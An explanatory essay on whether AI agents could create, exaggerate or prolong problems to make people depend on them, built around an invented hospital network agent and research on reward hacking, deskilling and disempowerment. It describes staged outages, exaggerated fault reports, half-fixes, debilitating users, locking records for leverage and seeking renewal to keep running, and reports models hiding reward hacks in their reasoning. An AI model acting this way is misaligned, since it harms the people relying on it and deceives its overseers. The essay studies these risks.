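# Could an AI system engineer crises to make people dependent on it?

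## The concern and the ideas needed to follow it

Researchers who study AI risks have raised the possibility that an AI system might create, exaggerate or prolong problems so that people need it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early and very simple example, in which an office robot that earns a score for cleaning up messes "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a catalogue of ways AI could harm whole societies, used the word "racketeering" for a system that creates new problems for a user which increase the user's reliance on it. Both papers describe possibilities, the first using a fictional robot and the second using short invented stories.

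In another invented case, a hospital puts an AI agent in charge of its internal network, which carries patient records, laboratory results and drug orders between wards. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions on computers. Each year the hospital decides whether to renew the agent's contract by counting the outages the agent has resolved. The obvious way to score well is to make honest repairs. When a link fails, the agent finds the broken part, routes traffic around it and logs the outage as resolved.

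The agent could also raise the count in other ways. It could cause an outage, for example by changing a setting at night to cut the pharmacy off from the wards, then reversing the change ten minutes later and recording a repair. It could overstate a minor fault, reporting that it rescued the laboratory's connection from collapse when a switch was losing a few messages an hour and nobody had noticed. Or it could leave a fault half-fixed, for example by restarting a server each time it freezes without repairing the program that slowly uses up its memory.

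The count is a poor measure even if nobody cheats, because an agent that removes the causes of outages will have fewer outages to resolve later. Suppose the memory fault freezes the server once a week. An agent that repairs the program after the first freeze resolves one outage that year, while an agent that only restarts the server each time resolves fifty-two.

A system manufactures a problem, in the sense used here, if it creates, exaggerates or prolongs the problem because of the reliance that results. Reliance means using a system for a task, whether or not one could easily stop. The definition includes the reason for the act because each of these acts can also be innocent. Competent engineers take networks down by mistake, cautious ones raise alarms that come to nothing, and a restart is often the right thing to do at three in the morning. The hospital's log could look much the same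 whether or not the problem was manufactured.

### How developers train an agent

Engineers directly program very little of what a modern AI system does. They build a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called weights, and use a training procedure to set them. The agent could therefore cut off the pharmacy even though no engineer would write an instruction telling it to.

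The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides AI development into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound over weeks or months. A language model practises predicting the next piece of a text, and picks up a broad stock of facts and patterns as it improves. The text presumably includes manuals on network repair and accounts of contractors who padded their bills, so a model may be able to describe this kind of overcharging long before anything gives it a reason to do it.

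Later stages turn this general model into a useful product, and one of the main methods is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the reward comes from people who judge the model's outputs, and sometimes from an automatic check, such as a program that tests whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs. To train the hospital agent, a supplier might build thousands of simulated networks, break them in various ways, and give a reward each time a monitoring program registers that an outage has ended.

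Reward in this sense is a number used in a training procedure. The hospital's yearly count becomes a reward if the supplier uses the hospital's logs to train the next version of the agent. The count has a weaker influence if the supplier keeps the versions whose contracts hospitals renew and retires the others. In that case, it affects which versions stay in use but isn't used to train any of them.

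### What an agent can touch

A model by itself only produces outputs such as text. Developers make it an agent by surrounding it with software that turns some of those outputs into actions, feeds the results back, and lets the model choose the next step. This software can give the model a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* describes programming agents that now take an instruction, change several files, run tests and submit the code for review.

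How much harm an agent could do depends on where people put it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of the setting: criticality (how important the connected systems are), access (the channels and resources through which the agent can affect the world) and permissions (what it has authority to do). A hospital network is among the most critical office systems. Permissions determine which of the bad behaviours the agent can carry out. An agent that may only read logs and write reports can still overstate a fault. Leaving a fault half-fixed requires permission to make repairs. Much the same permission is enough to cause an outage, since an agent that can restart a frozen server can usually restart a healthy one.

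### Reward hacking, misalignment and instrumental goals

Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the designers did not want. It can happen because the score is only a stand-in for their actual goal. Amodei and colleagues noted that a robot rewarded for seeing no messes could close its eyes. They also imagined a designer who notices that cleaning robots use more bleach when they clean more, and so rewards bleach use. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain. Bleach use was a good measure of cleaning only until the designer rewarded it, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law.

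In 2016 this was largely a theoretical worry with a few curious examples, but it is now an ordinary engineering problem. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports tests of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text-based games built to contain detectable cheats. For most models and games, cheating rose with the difficulty of the task. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not end it, and when models could keep memories between games, cheating tended to recur once it had started. Cheating at a game is different from making trouble for a person who then needs help. A finding about programming agents is a little closer to the hospital example. In the coding experiments of *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), models submitted code containing a reward hack and, in their written reasoning, either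 omitted the hack or presented it as legitimate or preventive. An AI system that logged an unnecessary restart as preventive maintenance would be doing something similar.

A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. One cause is a badly chosen target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that they were right, without making them more accurate. Another cause is that a system can learn the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The hospital agent could go wrong in the same way. In every simulated network, the agent received a reward after an outage ended, so it might have learned to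 end outages, although the supplier wanted it to keep the network running. As long as all outages come from outside, nobody can tell which of the two it learned.

Words such as "aim" and "goal" are shorthand for what a system's behaviour tends to bring about across many situations. They do not imply that the system has an inner life, and a misaligned system need not be hostile to anyone.

An instrumental goal is something sought because it helps to reach other goals. The usual example for humans is money, and the standard one for an AI agent is staying in operation, because an agent that is switched off can no longer pursue any goal. Critch and Russell noted that a system rewarded for user engagement has an incentive to prevent the user from turning it off, and that it might do so by deception or racketeering. An agent can seek to stay in operation even if its final goal is harmless. For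 example, an agent whose only goal was to keep patient records available might still try to get its own contract renewed if it judged that its replacement would do worse.

### Two routes to the same behaviour

These ideas allow two quite different explanations of why the hospital's agent might cut off the pharmacy.

The agent might have learned to cause outages without planning to. At some point in training it restarted a healthy machine, perhaps by chance. The monitoring program recorded an outage and then a recovery, and gave the agent a reward. The training procedure made that behaviour slightly more likely, and after enough repetitions it became a habit. The agent didn't need any notion of the contract, the hospital's reliance, or its own future. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, an email assistant comes to make its users anxious in the same way, and they stress that the company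 had not designed the harm.

Or the agent might choose outages as a means to some goal. It has information about how the hospital decides on renewal, and works out that more outages this year make it more likely to be running next year. This could happen even if training never rewarded anything like it. The agent would have to be able to model its own situation and plan over months, and it would have to prefer staying in service strongly enough to accept the harm and the risk of discovery.

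The difference affects which remedies would work. If the hospital switched to a flat fee, a planning agent would lose its reason to cause outages, while an agent with a trained habit might keep restarting healthy machines for no benefit. Fixing the score used in training should do a lot to prevent the habit but might do nothing to prevent the planning. Both routes can also operate at once, since training that happens to reward a manufactured outage may also reward any planning that led to it.

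### What would have to be true

Judging the concern means asking whether AI systems have an incentive to make themselves needed in this way, whether they have the ability, and whether there is evidence of them doing it. These questions can have different answers. The hospital's contract creates an incentive in principle, but an agent whose training never touched on contracts may not respond to it. An agent with full control of the network can break it, but so can every human administrator, most of whom never would. If the agent did cause an outage, that would count as evidence only if the resulting reliance explained why the agent caused it. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems are mainly evidence about ability, and what they show about motive is a separate question.

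### How far organisations trust agents in late 2026

Ability depends partly on permissions, and organisations are handing these out quickly in some kinds of work and warily in others.

AI use has gone furthest in programming. In a 2026 survey of professional developers, 90 per cent used AI coding agents at work at least once a week, according to Gulf News' *90% of developers surveyed now use AI coding agents at work*. The survey was run by JetBrains, which sells such tools. On GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, agents started over 40 per cent of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. That came to 110 million pull requests, and projects accepted 90 per cent of those involving agents within two weeks, against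 about 86 per cent of the rest, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. The high acceptance rate doesn't show whether the code is good or reviewers are approving it without checking it carefully.

Companies are more careful with running systems, such as the one in the hospital case. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) describes a survey in which 90 per cent of companies wanted to move toward autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77 per cent said they hesitate to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. Only 19 per cent of their IT operations were automated, and 51 per cent said they lacked enough oversight of how their agents perform.

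A minority of organisations have already dropped the approval step for some work. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reported an August survey of 140 respondents. Of these, 27 per cent said their organisations let some low-risk agents change live systems with no human review. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share that allowed this or was building toward it fell from 75 per cent in July to 56 per cent in August. VentureBeat ran both surveys on separate, self-selected groups of its readers and panel members, so the size of the drop may be unreliable, although it also appeared among the respondents who make the final purchasing decisions.

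In security and network maintenance, the tasks already resemble the hospital agent's job. myITforum's *Agentic AI in Real IT Workflows* (2026), an enthusiastic article for practitioners, lists sorting incoming incidents, repairing security weaknesses, and setting up and monitoring systems. It recommends human approval for anything irreversible. A restart is reversible, so that rule might well allow the half-fix without approval. ITWeb's *What agentic NetOps actually means*, drawing on a paper that a network-security vendor sponsored, describes an agent that can receive a request for a connection, map the path, assess the risk, make the change, check the result and write the audit record. If the hospital's agent worked like this, the hospital would count resolved outages from records the agent had written.

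## How manufactured dependence differs from ordinary dependence

A hospital depends on its network agent if it cannot stop relying on the agent without serious loss. This can happen innocently. The agent is quick and works at night, and after three years nobody on the staff remembers how the routers work. A hospital whose agent had been causing the outages it repaired could end up in the same position. Because the hospital's present need for the agent can be the same in both cases, identifying the kind of dependence requires knowing how the need arose.

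### Racketeering

Critch and Russell introduced the word while discussing a simple case in which one person hands tasks to one AI system, and the system's score goes up when the person uses it more. They write that such a system might learn to create new problems that increase the user's reliance on it, and give two brief examples: debilitating the user and raising others' expectations of the user.

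Debilitating someone takes away an ability they had. A writing assistant might do this to a manager by drafting all her letters and criticizing the ones she drafts herself, until she loses the confidence to write her own. Raising expectations makes her job harder without reducing her abilities. If the assistant answers every message within a minute, in faultless prose, her colleagues come to expect that, and she can no longer handle her correspondence alone as she did last year. In both cases nothing has broken and the assistant gives her real help.

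Critch and Russell list racketeering beside deception. A deceptive system tricks the user into thinking it is more helpful than it is, whereas a racketeering system may be as helpful as it seems, because it solves a real problem that it also caused. They also use the term more broadly than people usually do. A human racketeer knows what he is doing and usually wants money, but their system only needs to have learned a behaviour that is rewarded.

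### A three-part test

The definition covers new problems. If it also takes in problems that a system exaggerates or prolongs, it becomes a test with three parts. A system manufactures a problem when:

1. the problem would be absent, or smaller, without the system;
2. the system offers relief from the problem;
3. the reliance that results explains why the system behaves as it does, either because the system aims at that reliance or because training rewarded behaviour that produced it.

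If the agent had not exaggerated, the person would believe their problem was smaller, but the laboratory's faulty switch would still lose the same few messages an hour.

Many businesses sell solutions to problems they cause. A carmaker, for example, sells both cars that break down and the spare parts to fix them. Whether this is a racket depends on why the company builds its cars that way, and in particular on whether it would build sturdier ones if someone else sold the parts. Similarly, whether an AI system is manufacturing dependence depends on why it causes the problems it helps solve, which is a question about its aims or its training history.

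An AI system can learn to manufacture dependence even if its training score doesn't measure reliance directly. In the hospital case, the monitoring program counted recoveries, but the hospital needed the agent for each one, so a habit of causing outages would develop because of that need. The office robot that makes messes to clean them up is a borderline case, because it creates work for itself but its score can rise without anyone becoming more reliant on it.

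An explanation of this kind does not require a mind. Critch and Russell mention ants that feed on acacia trees until they can no longer digest anything else, and so end up guarding the only plant that can feed them. The trees don't plan this, but if trees with this effect on ants left more offspring because dependent ants make better guards, then the ants' dependence would explain why the trees have the effect. Training could produce the same pattern in an AI system, with reward taking the place of offspring.

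### Four forms

The hospital agent could create an outage, exaggerate a fault or prolong one. It could also weaken the user or the alternatives, a form called debilitation. For example, it could volunteer to handle every drill in which staff would otherwise practise manual repair, reorganise the network's settings so that no other tool can read them, or report a rival product as a security risk. Debilitation is harder to notice because it needs no outages. Logged incidents might fall every year, and the hospital would discover the problem only when it tried to stop using the agent.

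*Agency in the Age of AI* (Swarup, 2025) lists six ways an adversary could reduce someone's agency, meaning their ability to choose their own goals and make effective plans to reach them. The adversary could stop the person's actions from working, spoil their planning, or steer what they want. It could also convince them that what they want is out of reach, damage their ability to form true beliefs, or change their surroundings until only bad options remain. The four forms overlap with most of this list.

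| Form | Example from the hospital | Closest of the six attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creating a problem | Cutting the pharmacy off at night | Stopping actions from working; leaving only bad options |
| Exaggerating a problem | Reporting that the laboratory's link nearly collapsed | Damaging beliefs; making goals seem out of reach |
| Prolonging a problem | Restarting a server without repairing the program | Stopping actions from working |
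| Weakening the user or the alternatives | Taking over every repair drill; making the settings unreadable to other tools | Spoiling planning; leaving only bad options |

None of the four forms corresponds to steering what a person wants. A companion chatbot could make someone want its company without giving them any problem to solve, and the three-part test would not cover this. It may be harmful, but in a different way from the dependence the test is meant to identify.

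Swarup's list doesn't include relief. His adversary succeeds when the victim fails, whereas a racketeering system needs the victim to keep succeeding with its help, because a hospital that can't function can't renew a contract. Manufactured dependence may therefore feel to the victim like a steady gain in what they can do. Swarup also points out that all six attacks can happen without an adversary. For example, someone might finish a programming course and find that AI tools have reduced the demand for programmers. Their options have become worse, but the list alone isn't enough to tell whether anyone profited from making them worse.

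### Convenience and loss of skill

Most people who come to depend on AI tools probably do so because the tools are handy. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on chatbots but did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires for AI dependence. Participants described dependence as using chatbots constantly, saving effort, and handing tasks over, none of which requires a manufactured problem. They also felt that their own abilities were wasting away, though this was their impression rather than a measured decline. The sample may not be typical, because the researchers recruited partly through an internal newsletter for interns.

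In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares how well 19 doctors in four Polish clinics found adenomas without the software, before and after the clinics introduced it. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without it.

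The patients in the later period were a little younger and included more men. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower. But they did not assign doctors or periods at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the season, a trend over time or a change in the mix of patients could account for the drop. The review found no other direct evidence of such skill loss.

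A later Norwegian trial did not find this loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the software, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after they lost it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

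For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of detection to a 12 per cent rise. The Polish estimate lies outside that range, but the two teams counted different things and measured at different times. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so attention may slip while help is available and recover once it is gone. It is still unclear whether AI assistance weakens this skill. Even if it does, neither study gives any reason to think the software behaves as it does because the doctors' skill declines, so this would be ordinary dependence.

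### Enfeeblement and gradual disempowerment

Enfeeblement is a society's loss of abilities through handing tasks to machines, and it can happen without anyone intending it. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) summarises the idea, which it credits to Stuart Russell, as people gradually losing the knowledge they need to maintain their own civilisation and becoming "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". The paper argues that people could also suffer a greater loss, that of the ability to work out what matters to them, commit to it and coordinate with others around it.

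*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this could happen through many small, sensible decisions to delegate. Someone who lets an AI system handle their finances may lose the skill of budgeting and then the ability to notice when the system's advice is bad. The paper claims that past some point the process reinforces itself and becomes practically impossible to reverse. It presents this as a possibility, and the colonoscopy results are a reminder that handing over a task doesn't always destroy the skill.

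Organisations can reach the same position while keeping all their formal powers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off but still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. A hospital that nobody deceived has this problem as much as one whose AI agent manufactured crises to make itself needed. A fallback system, retained experts and a rehearsed changeover plan all make switching the system off easier.

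Gradual disempowerment is a broader process, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture because these institutions no longer need them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that these institutions now serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote, choose what to buy and do the work the institutions rely on. In the United States, wages make up about 60 per cent of national output, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI systems do the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, who then have less to spend and less bargaining power.

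Competition drives the change. A company that insists on close human oversight is slower than a rival that doesn't, and may eventually fail. Companies and individuals also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes that outcome more likely. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this can happen without AI systems seeking power together, and that making each system faithful to its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

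Their argument is a forecast, and one of their own figures gives some reason to doubt it. The wage share of American output has been remarkably stable for over a century despite extensive automation. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move on to more complex ones, while AI might compete with people at nearly all mental work. If they are right, humanity could become dependent on AI without anyone manufacturing a problem.

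Ordinary dependence can still create opportunities for manufactured dependence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that where society already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did. A contract that pays per outage is one such reward. The opportunities would grow if such contracts were common and few people could check the work.

### Dependence in conversations and incident records

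Two large bodies of evidence from 2026 give some idea of what dependence on AI looks like in practice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment potential.

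Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, about one in 1,300. Rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. The team also rated how dependent people were on the chatbot, from those who checked it habitually to those who wrote that they couldn't get through the day without it. Conversations that showed more dependence also showed more potential for disempowerment.

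The ratings describe the state of a conversation, not how a person came to depend on the system. But Sharma and colleagues report that, in conversations with a risk of distorted beliefs, users most often sought out the distortion and built on it themselves. The system usually contributed by agreeing with them. That is bad for the user, but it is different from giving the user a new problem and then offering to solve it.

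The other collection is a set of 695 AI incidents from two public databases, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They found that 54 of the incidents involved unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency. In 49 of these, the person took part at every step, typically by talking to a chatbot. In the other five, the system acted largely on its own. The databases include only incidents that the press or the public noticed, so the figures are weak evidence of how common dependency is.

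One of the five is a fatal crash. A Tesla driver had used the car's Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip the system was on for 37 minutes. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, and the car gave him seven visual and six audible warnings. He depended on a system that had usually worked and that was warning him to rely on it less. A very different case in the same category is a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy, which alleged that a companion chatbot had fuelled his obsessive attachment. Wang and colleagues grouped the two cases because they sorted incidents by what happened to the person. To find manufactured dependence in such a database, somebody would have to review the cases and ask why each system behaved as it did.

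### Hard cases

If an agent breaks something by accident and then repairs it, any reliance that results doesn't explain the breakage, so the problem isn't a manufactured one. In real accidents, the agent often doesn't repair the damage at all. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing what a booking system allowed, and then reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. They also describe a telecommunications company's bot that kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. But if the developer later trains the agent on records that credit it for each repair, and breakages become more frequent as a result, the later ones are no longer accidents in the same sense.

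A problem can be manufactured openly, because the test doesn't require concealment. Suppose the agent locked the patient records and announced that it would unlock them once the hospital renewed its contract. That would be a manufactured problem, much like a human protection racket, because the agent created the problem and offered the relief to keep the hospital using it. If the agent demanded money or a copy of the records instead, it would be committing extortion, because its aim would not be to keep the hospital reliant on it. The practical difference between an open threat and a concealed scheme is that a hospital facing a threat already knows who caused the problem.

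A true warning can benefit the agent that gives it. If the agent correctly reports that the server will freeze every week and that somebody has to watch it, nobody has manufactured the problem, because it would be just as large without the agent. This holds even if the agent gave the warning only to improve its chances of renewal. That motive is a good reason to check the claim, but a poor one to reject it. The agent can still exaggerate a problem using only true statements. If it reports every fault that it alone can handle but leaves out the cheap repair that would end them, the hospital will think the problem is bigger than it is.

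Suppose, as a last case, that a company trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, which helps attackers, and then sells a service that uses the model to find and fix those flaws. A critic could call this racketeering. It resembles a kind of harm in Critch and Russell's classification, "a popular product that creates problems and partially solves them only for its users", and one of their stories describes a firm that grows this way.

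The laboratory could reply that the flaws already existed, that a rival would have built a similar model within months, and that defenders are better off getting one first. If so, the danger would be about as large without this laboratory. But the reply defends the industry less well than it defends any one laboratory, because every laboratory can say the same about its rivals, and the danger might well be smaller if none of them had built such models.

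Demand for protection would also have to be the reason the laboratory built the model. A laboratory that released a dangerous ability without cheap safeguards so that customers would need its paid service would meet this condition, but one that built a model for general use and noticed the defensive market afterwards would not. Establishing the motive would require evidence of how the company made its decisions, because selling the service isn't enough to prove it. Even then, people would have manufactured the problem using an AI system, rather than the system doing so itself.

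### Does endorsement separate good reliance from bad?

Some dependence is fine. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. These people have lost a skill, but they can still see their situation accurately and act on what they value. Deferring to someone else is not harmful in itself either, since patients routinely defer to doctors. These cases suggest a simple rule that dependence is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, knowing how it arose and what they would lose by leaving. The rule correctly rules out the racketeering agent, because a hospital that learned its agent had caused half the outages would hardly endorse the arrangement.

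Users' approval of a conversation in the moment is a poor guide to what they will think of it on reflection. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Some people who sent personal messages written by the chatbot later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

Reflection has a weakness too, because it relies on abilities that dependence may have worn down. A person who can no longer tell good financial advice from bad is poorly placed to judge whether to keep the adviser. Their preferences may also have changed. Critch and Russell note that a technology can change its users' preferences, and that some people might welcome a change in their core values while others would find the idea horrific. It isn't obvious whether the endorsement should come from the person before the change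 or after it.

Endorsement also doesn't settle whether anyone manufactured the dependence. The young adults who felt their abilities slipping might regret relying on chatbots that had done nothing to trap them. A busy hospital might learn about the staged outages and keep the agent anyway because it was still cheaper than the alternative. The rule helps us judge whether dependence is bad for the person who has it, while the three-part test is about how the dependence arose.

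The rule is weakest where many people decide separately. Each company that drops human oversight to keep up with rivals might endorse its own decision with full information, yet all of them might regret the combined result. So it also helps to ask, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does, whether people could in practice take the work back. A hospital can find out by running its network without the agent for a weekend.

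## How training can reward a system for making problems

### The cleaning robot's score

Amodei and colleagues put no numbers on their example of the office robot that makes messes to clean up, but invented numbers can show how much the robot could gain. Suppose people leave ten messes in an eight-hour day. The robot takes two minutes to clean up a mess and one minute to make a new one by tipping over a bin, and it gets a point for every mess it cleans.

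A robot that cleans only the messes people leave works for 20 minutes, stands idle for 460, and finishes with 10 points. If it spends the idle time tipping over bins and cleaning up after itself, it earns a point every three minutes. It can fit in 153 rounds and finish with 163 points, though the office is no cleaner at closing time.

The extra points all come from idle time. If people left 240 messes a day, cleaning them would take all 480 minutes and earn 240 points, and every minute spent on bins would lower the score. So the reward does harm only when there is too little real work to fill the robot's day. If a hospital agent earned a point per repair, doing its job well would leave it with too little work.

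Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) give a similar example in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. A robot vacuum rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever.

Amodei and colleagues consider capping the reward as one remedy, and note that the designer may need to cap the total rather than the reward at each moment. The robot with the bins never earns more than one point at a time, so a cap on single rewards would change nothing. With a cap of ten points a day, it would gain nothing by tipping over bins on an ordinary day, when real messes are enough to reach the cap. On a quiet day with six real messes, though, it could still tip over four bins to earn the remaining points.

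The designer could instead score the state of the room, for example by deducting a point for every minute a mess lies on the floor. An honest robot that starts on each mess at once loses 20 points a day. One that tips over bins has 163 messes to clean and loses 326, so the robot does best by making none. This reward also has loopholes. If the score depends on what the robot sees, the robot could cover the messes or close its eyes. It could also keep people out of the office, since they leave the ten messes.

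### Why a cycle can earn nothing

If the robot were scored only at closing time, on whether the room was clean, it would have very little information about which of its hundreds of actions had helped. Designers therefore add small rewards for progress along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. The point for each mess cleaned up is one such reward, but it is flawed because the robot loses no points for making a mess.

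Potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in 1999, removes the flaw. The designer gives every state *s* of the room a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. When an action takes the room from state *s* to state *s′*, the robot receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on.

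Let the potential be minus the number of messes and γ be 0.99. If the robot tips over a bin in a clean room, the potential falls from 0 to −1, and the robot receives 0.99 × (−1) − 0 = −0.99. If it cleans up on the next step, the potential returns to 0, and the robot receives 0.99 × 0 − (−1) = 1. Because that reward comes one step later, it is discounted to 0.99, which exactly cancels the −0.99 from tipping over the bin.

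They cancel in general, because each state along the way enters the sum twice with opposite signs. Over *T* steps, the extra rewards add up to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The total depends on where the robot started, where it ended and how long it took, but not on the route. A robot that returns to where it started gets the same total extra reward as one that stands still there for the same time.

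Shaping does not change the main reward. With γ below 1, the first term of that total shrinks towards zero over a long run, so the shaping adds the same amount to every course of action and cannot change which is best. If the supplier of the hospital agent kept the count of repairs as the main reward and added a shaped bonus, the agent would still gain reward by causing outages, since repairing them would raise the count. A potential that counts outages also does not discourage exaggeration, since an agent can make a small fault sound alarming in a report without changing the number of outages.

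### Three stories of learned racketeering

Critch and Russell wrote three stories in which a system is rewarded when people use it and ends up creating problems for them.

In "The Cynical Email Helper", a large company's assistant suggests replies to emails and privately explains each suggestion to the user. It is trained on whether the user sends the suggested reply. When Julia invites the user to a party at eight, the assistant suggests arriving at nine because of an earlier plan to see Kevin, and advises against mentioning Kevin in case Julia is jealous. Users send more of its replies when such notes make them nervous, so the assistant learns to write more of these notes. Users feel supported in a tricky situation, and the pattern takes years to become obvious. By then the warnings, once exaggerated, are partly true, because people have become used to guarded messages and take offence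 more easily.

"The Corrupt Mediator" is about software that helps governments negotiate. The company that makes it trains it to increase engagement, assuming that people use a good mediator more. The software learns to settle one short-term dispute after another while the agreements between the governments grow more complex, until nobody can handle foreign affairs without it. The officials in each dispute are relieved to see it resolved. Trade declines too gradually for anyone to blame a particular agreement, and no country can negotiate its way out alone.

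The third story, "Harmful A/B Testing", involves a product-testing system rather than an assistant or mediator. In A/B testing, a company shows different versions of a product to different groups of users and keeps the version that does better. The firm in the story, X-corp, has automated this and judges versions by growth in the number of users. The automated tests settle on versions that lead users to create problems for each other which only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees suspect harm, and one gets an outside audit. The auditors can't make sense of the testing system and find no conclusive evidence, and X-corp carries on.

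In all three stories, the company measures how much people use the product and takes that as a sign that it helps them. The makers of the email assistant later wish they had also asked users how they felt about their email. The stories are invented, and some require more of the training procedure than others.

### Rewards that come now and rewards that come later

The email assistant's behavior is the easiest to learn. The assistant writes an anxious note, the user sends the reply a minute later, and the assistant is rewarded. Training only has to reinforce the kind of note that gets better results. An assistant could learn to exaggerate even if it were trained on single exchanges, with no information about whether the user ever came back.

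Causing harm now for the sake of reliance later is harder to learn, because training has to credit the later gain to the earlier act. Suppose the hospital agent immediately loses 5 points for causing an outage, and 200 steps later the hospital, frightened by the outage, renews the contract, which earns the agent 100 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the renewal counts as about 13 points at the time of the outage, which outweighs the loss. With a discount factor of 0.95, it counts as less than a hundredth of a point. If each training run ends before the renewal, it counts as nothing. Even when the gain outweighs the loss, the agent has to cause an outage by chance during training, and training has to distinguish the outage's effect from those of the other 200 actions.

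The mediator falls in between. It is rewarded for settling today's dispute, while the complexity of its agreements brings in more work only later. Training that rewarded only the immediate settlement could still produce complex agreements if adding a clause were the quickest way to satisfy both sides. The governments' growing dependence would then be a side effect and would not explain the software's behaviour, so it would count as ordinary dependence under the three-part test. The dependence would be manufactured if training credited the reward from later disputes to the clauses that caused them.

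X-corp's tests can reward delayed effects without any system planning ahead. If the company waits three months before counting users, a version that causes trouble in the first month and attracts users in the third will win.

### Drawing the incentive

A diagram can sometimes show whether a design gives an agent any reason to influence a particular thing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Three kinds of node represent the agent's decision, its score (called utility), and everything else in the situation.

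An agent has an instrumental control incentive on some variable X if it can affect its expected score by way of X. To check this, take the agent's best policy and imagine that X alone responds as if the agent had chosen a different action *d*, while everything else that its decision affects stays the same. The incentive exists if this changes the expected score:

E[U with X as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[U]

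Both sides of the inequality are averages given what the agent knows when it decides, and the inequality has to hold for every optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues proved that at least one choice of numbers for a diagram creates such an incentive if and only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision to X and on from X to the score.

For the hospital agent with a count of repairs as its score, one path is:

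change to the settings → outage → hospital calls on the agent → repairs counted

The outage and the call are both on this path, so the agent may have an incentive to cause either. A second series of arrows runs from the outage to the staff's opinion of the agent, and then to the renewal of the contract. If training counts only this year's repairs, no arrow leads from the renewal to the score, so the agent has no incentive to win the renewal by influencing the staff's opinion. If the supplier trains the agent over several contract years, the renewal affects next year's repairs, which count toward the score, so the agent may then have that incentive.

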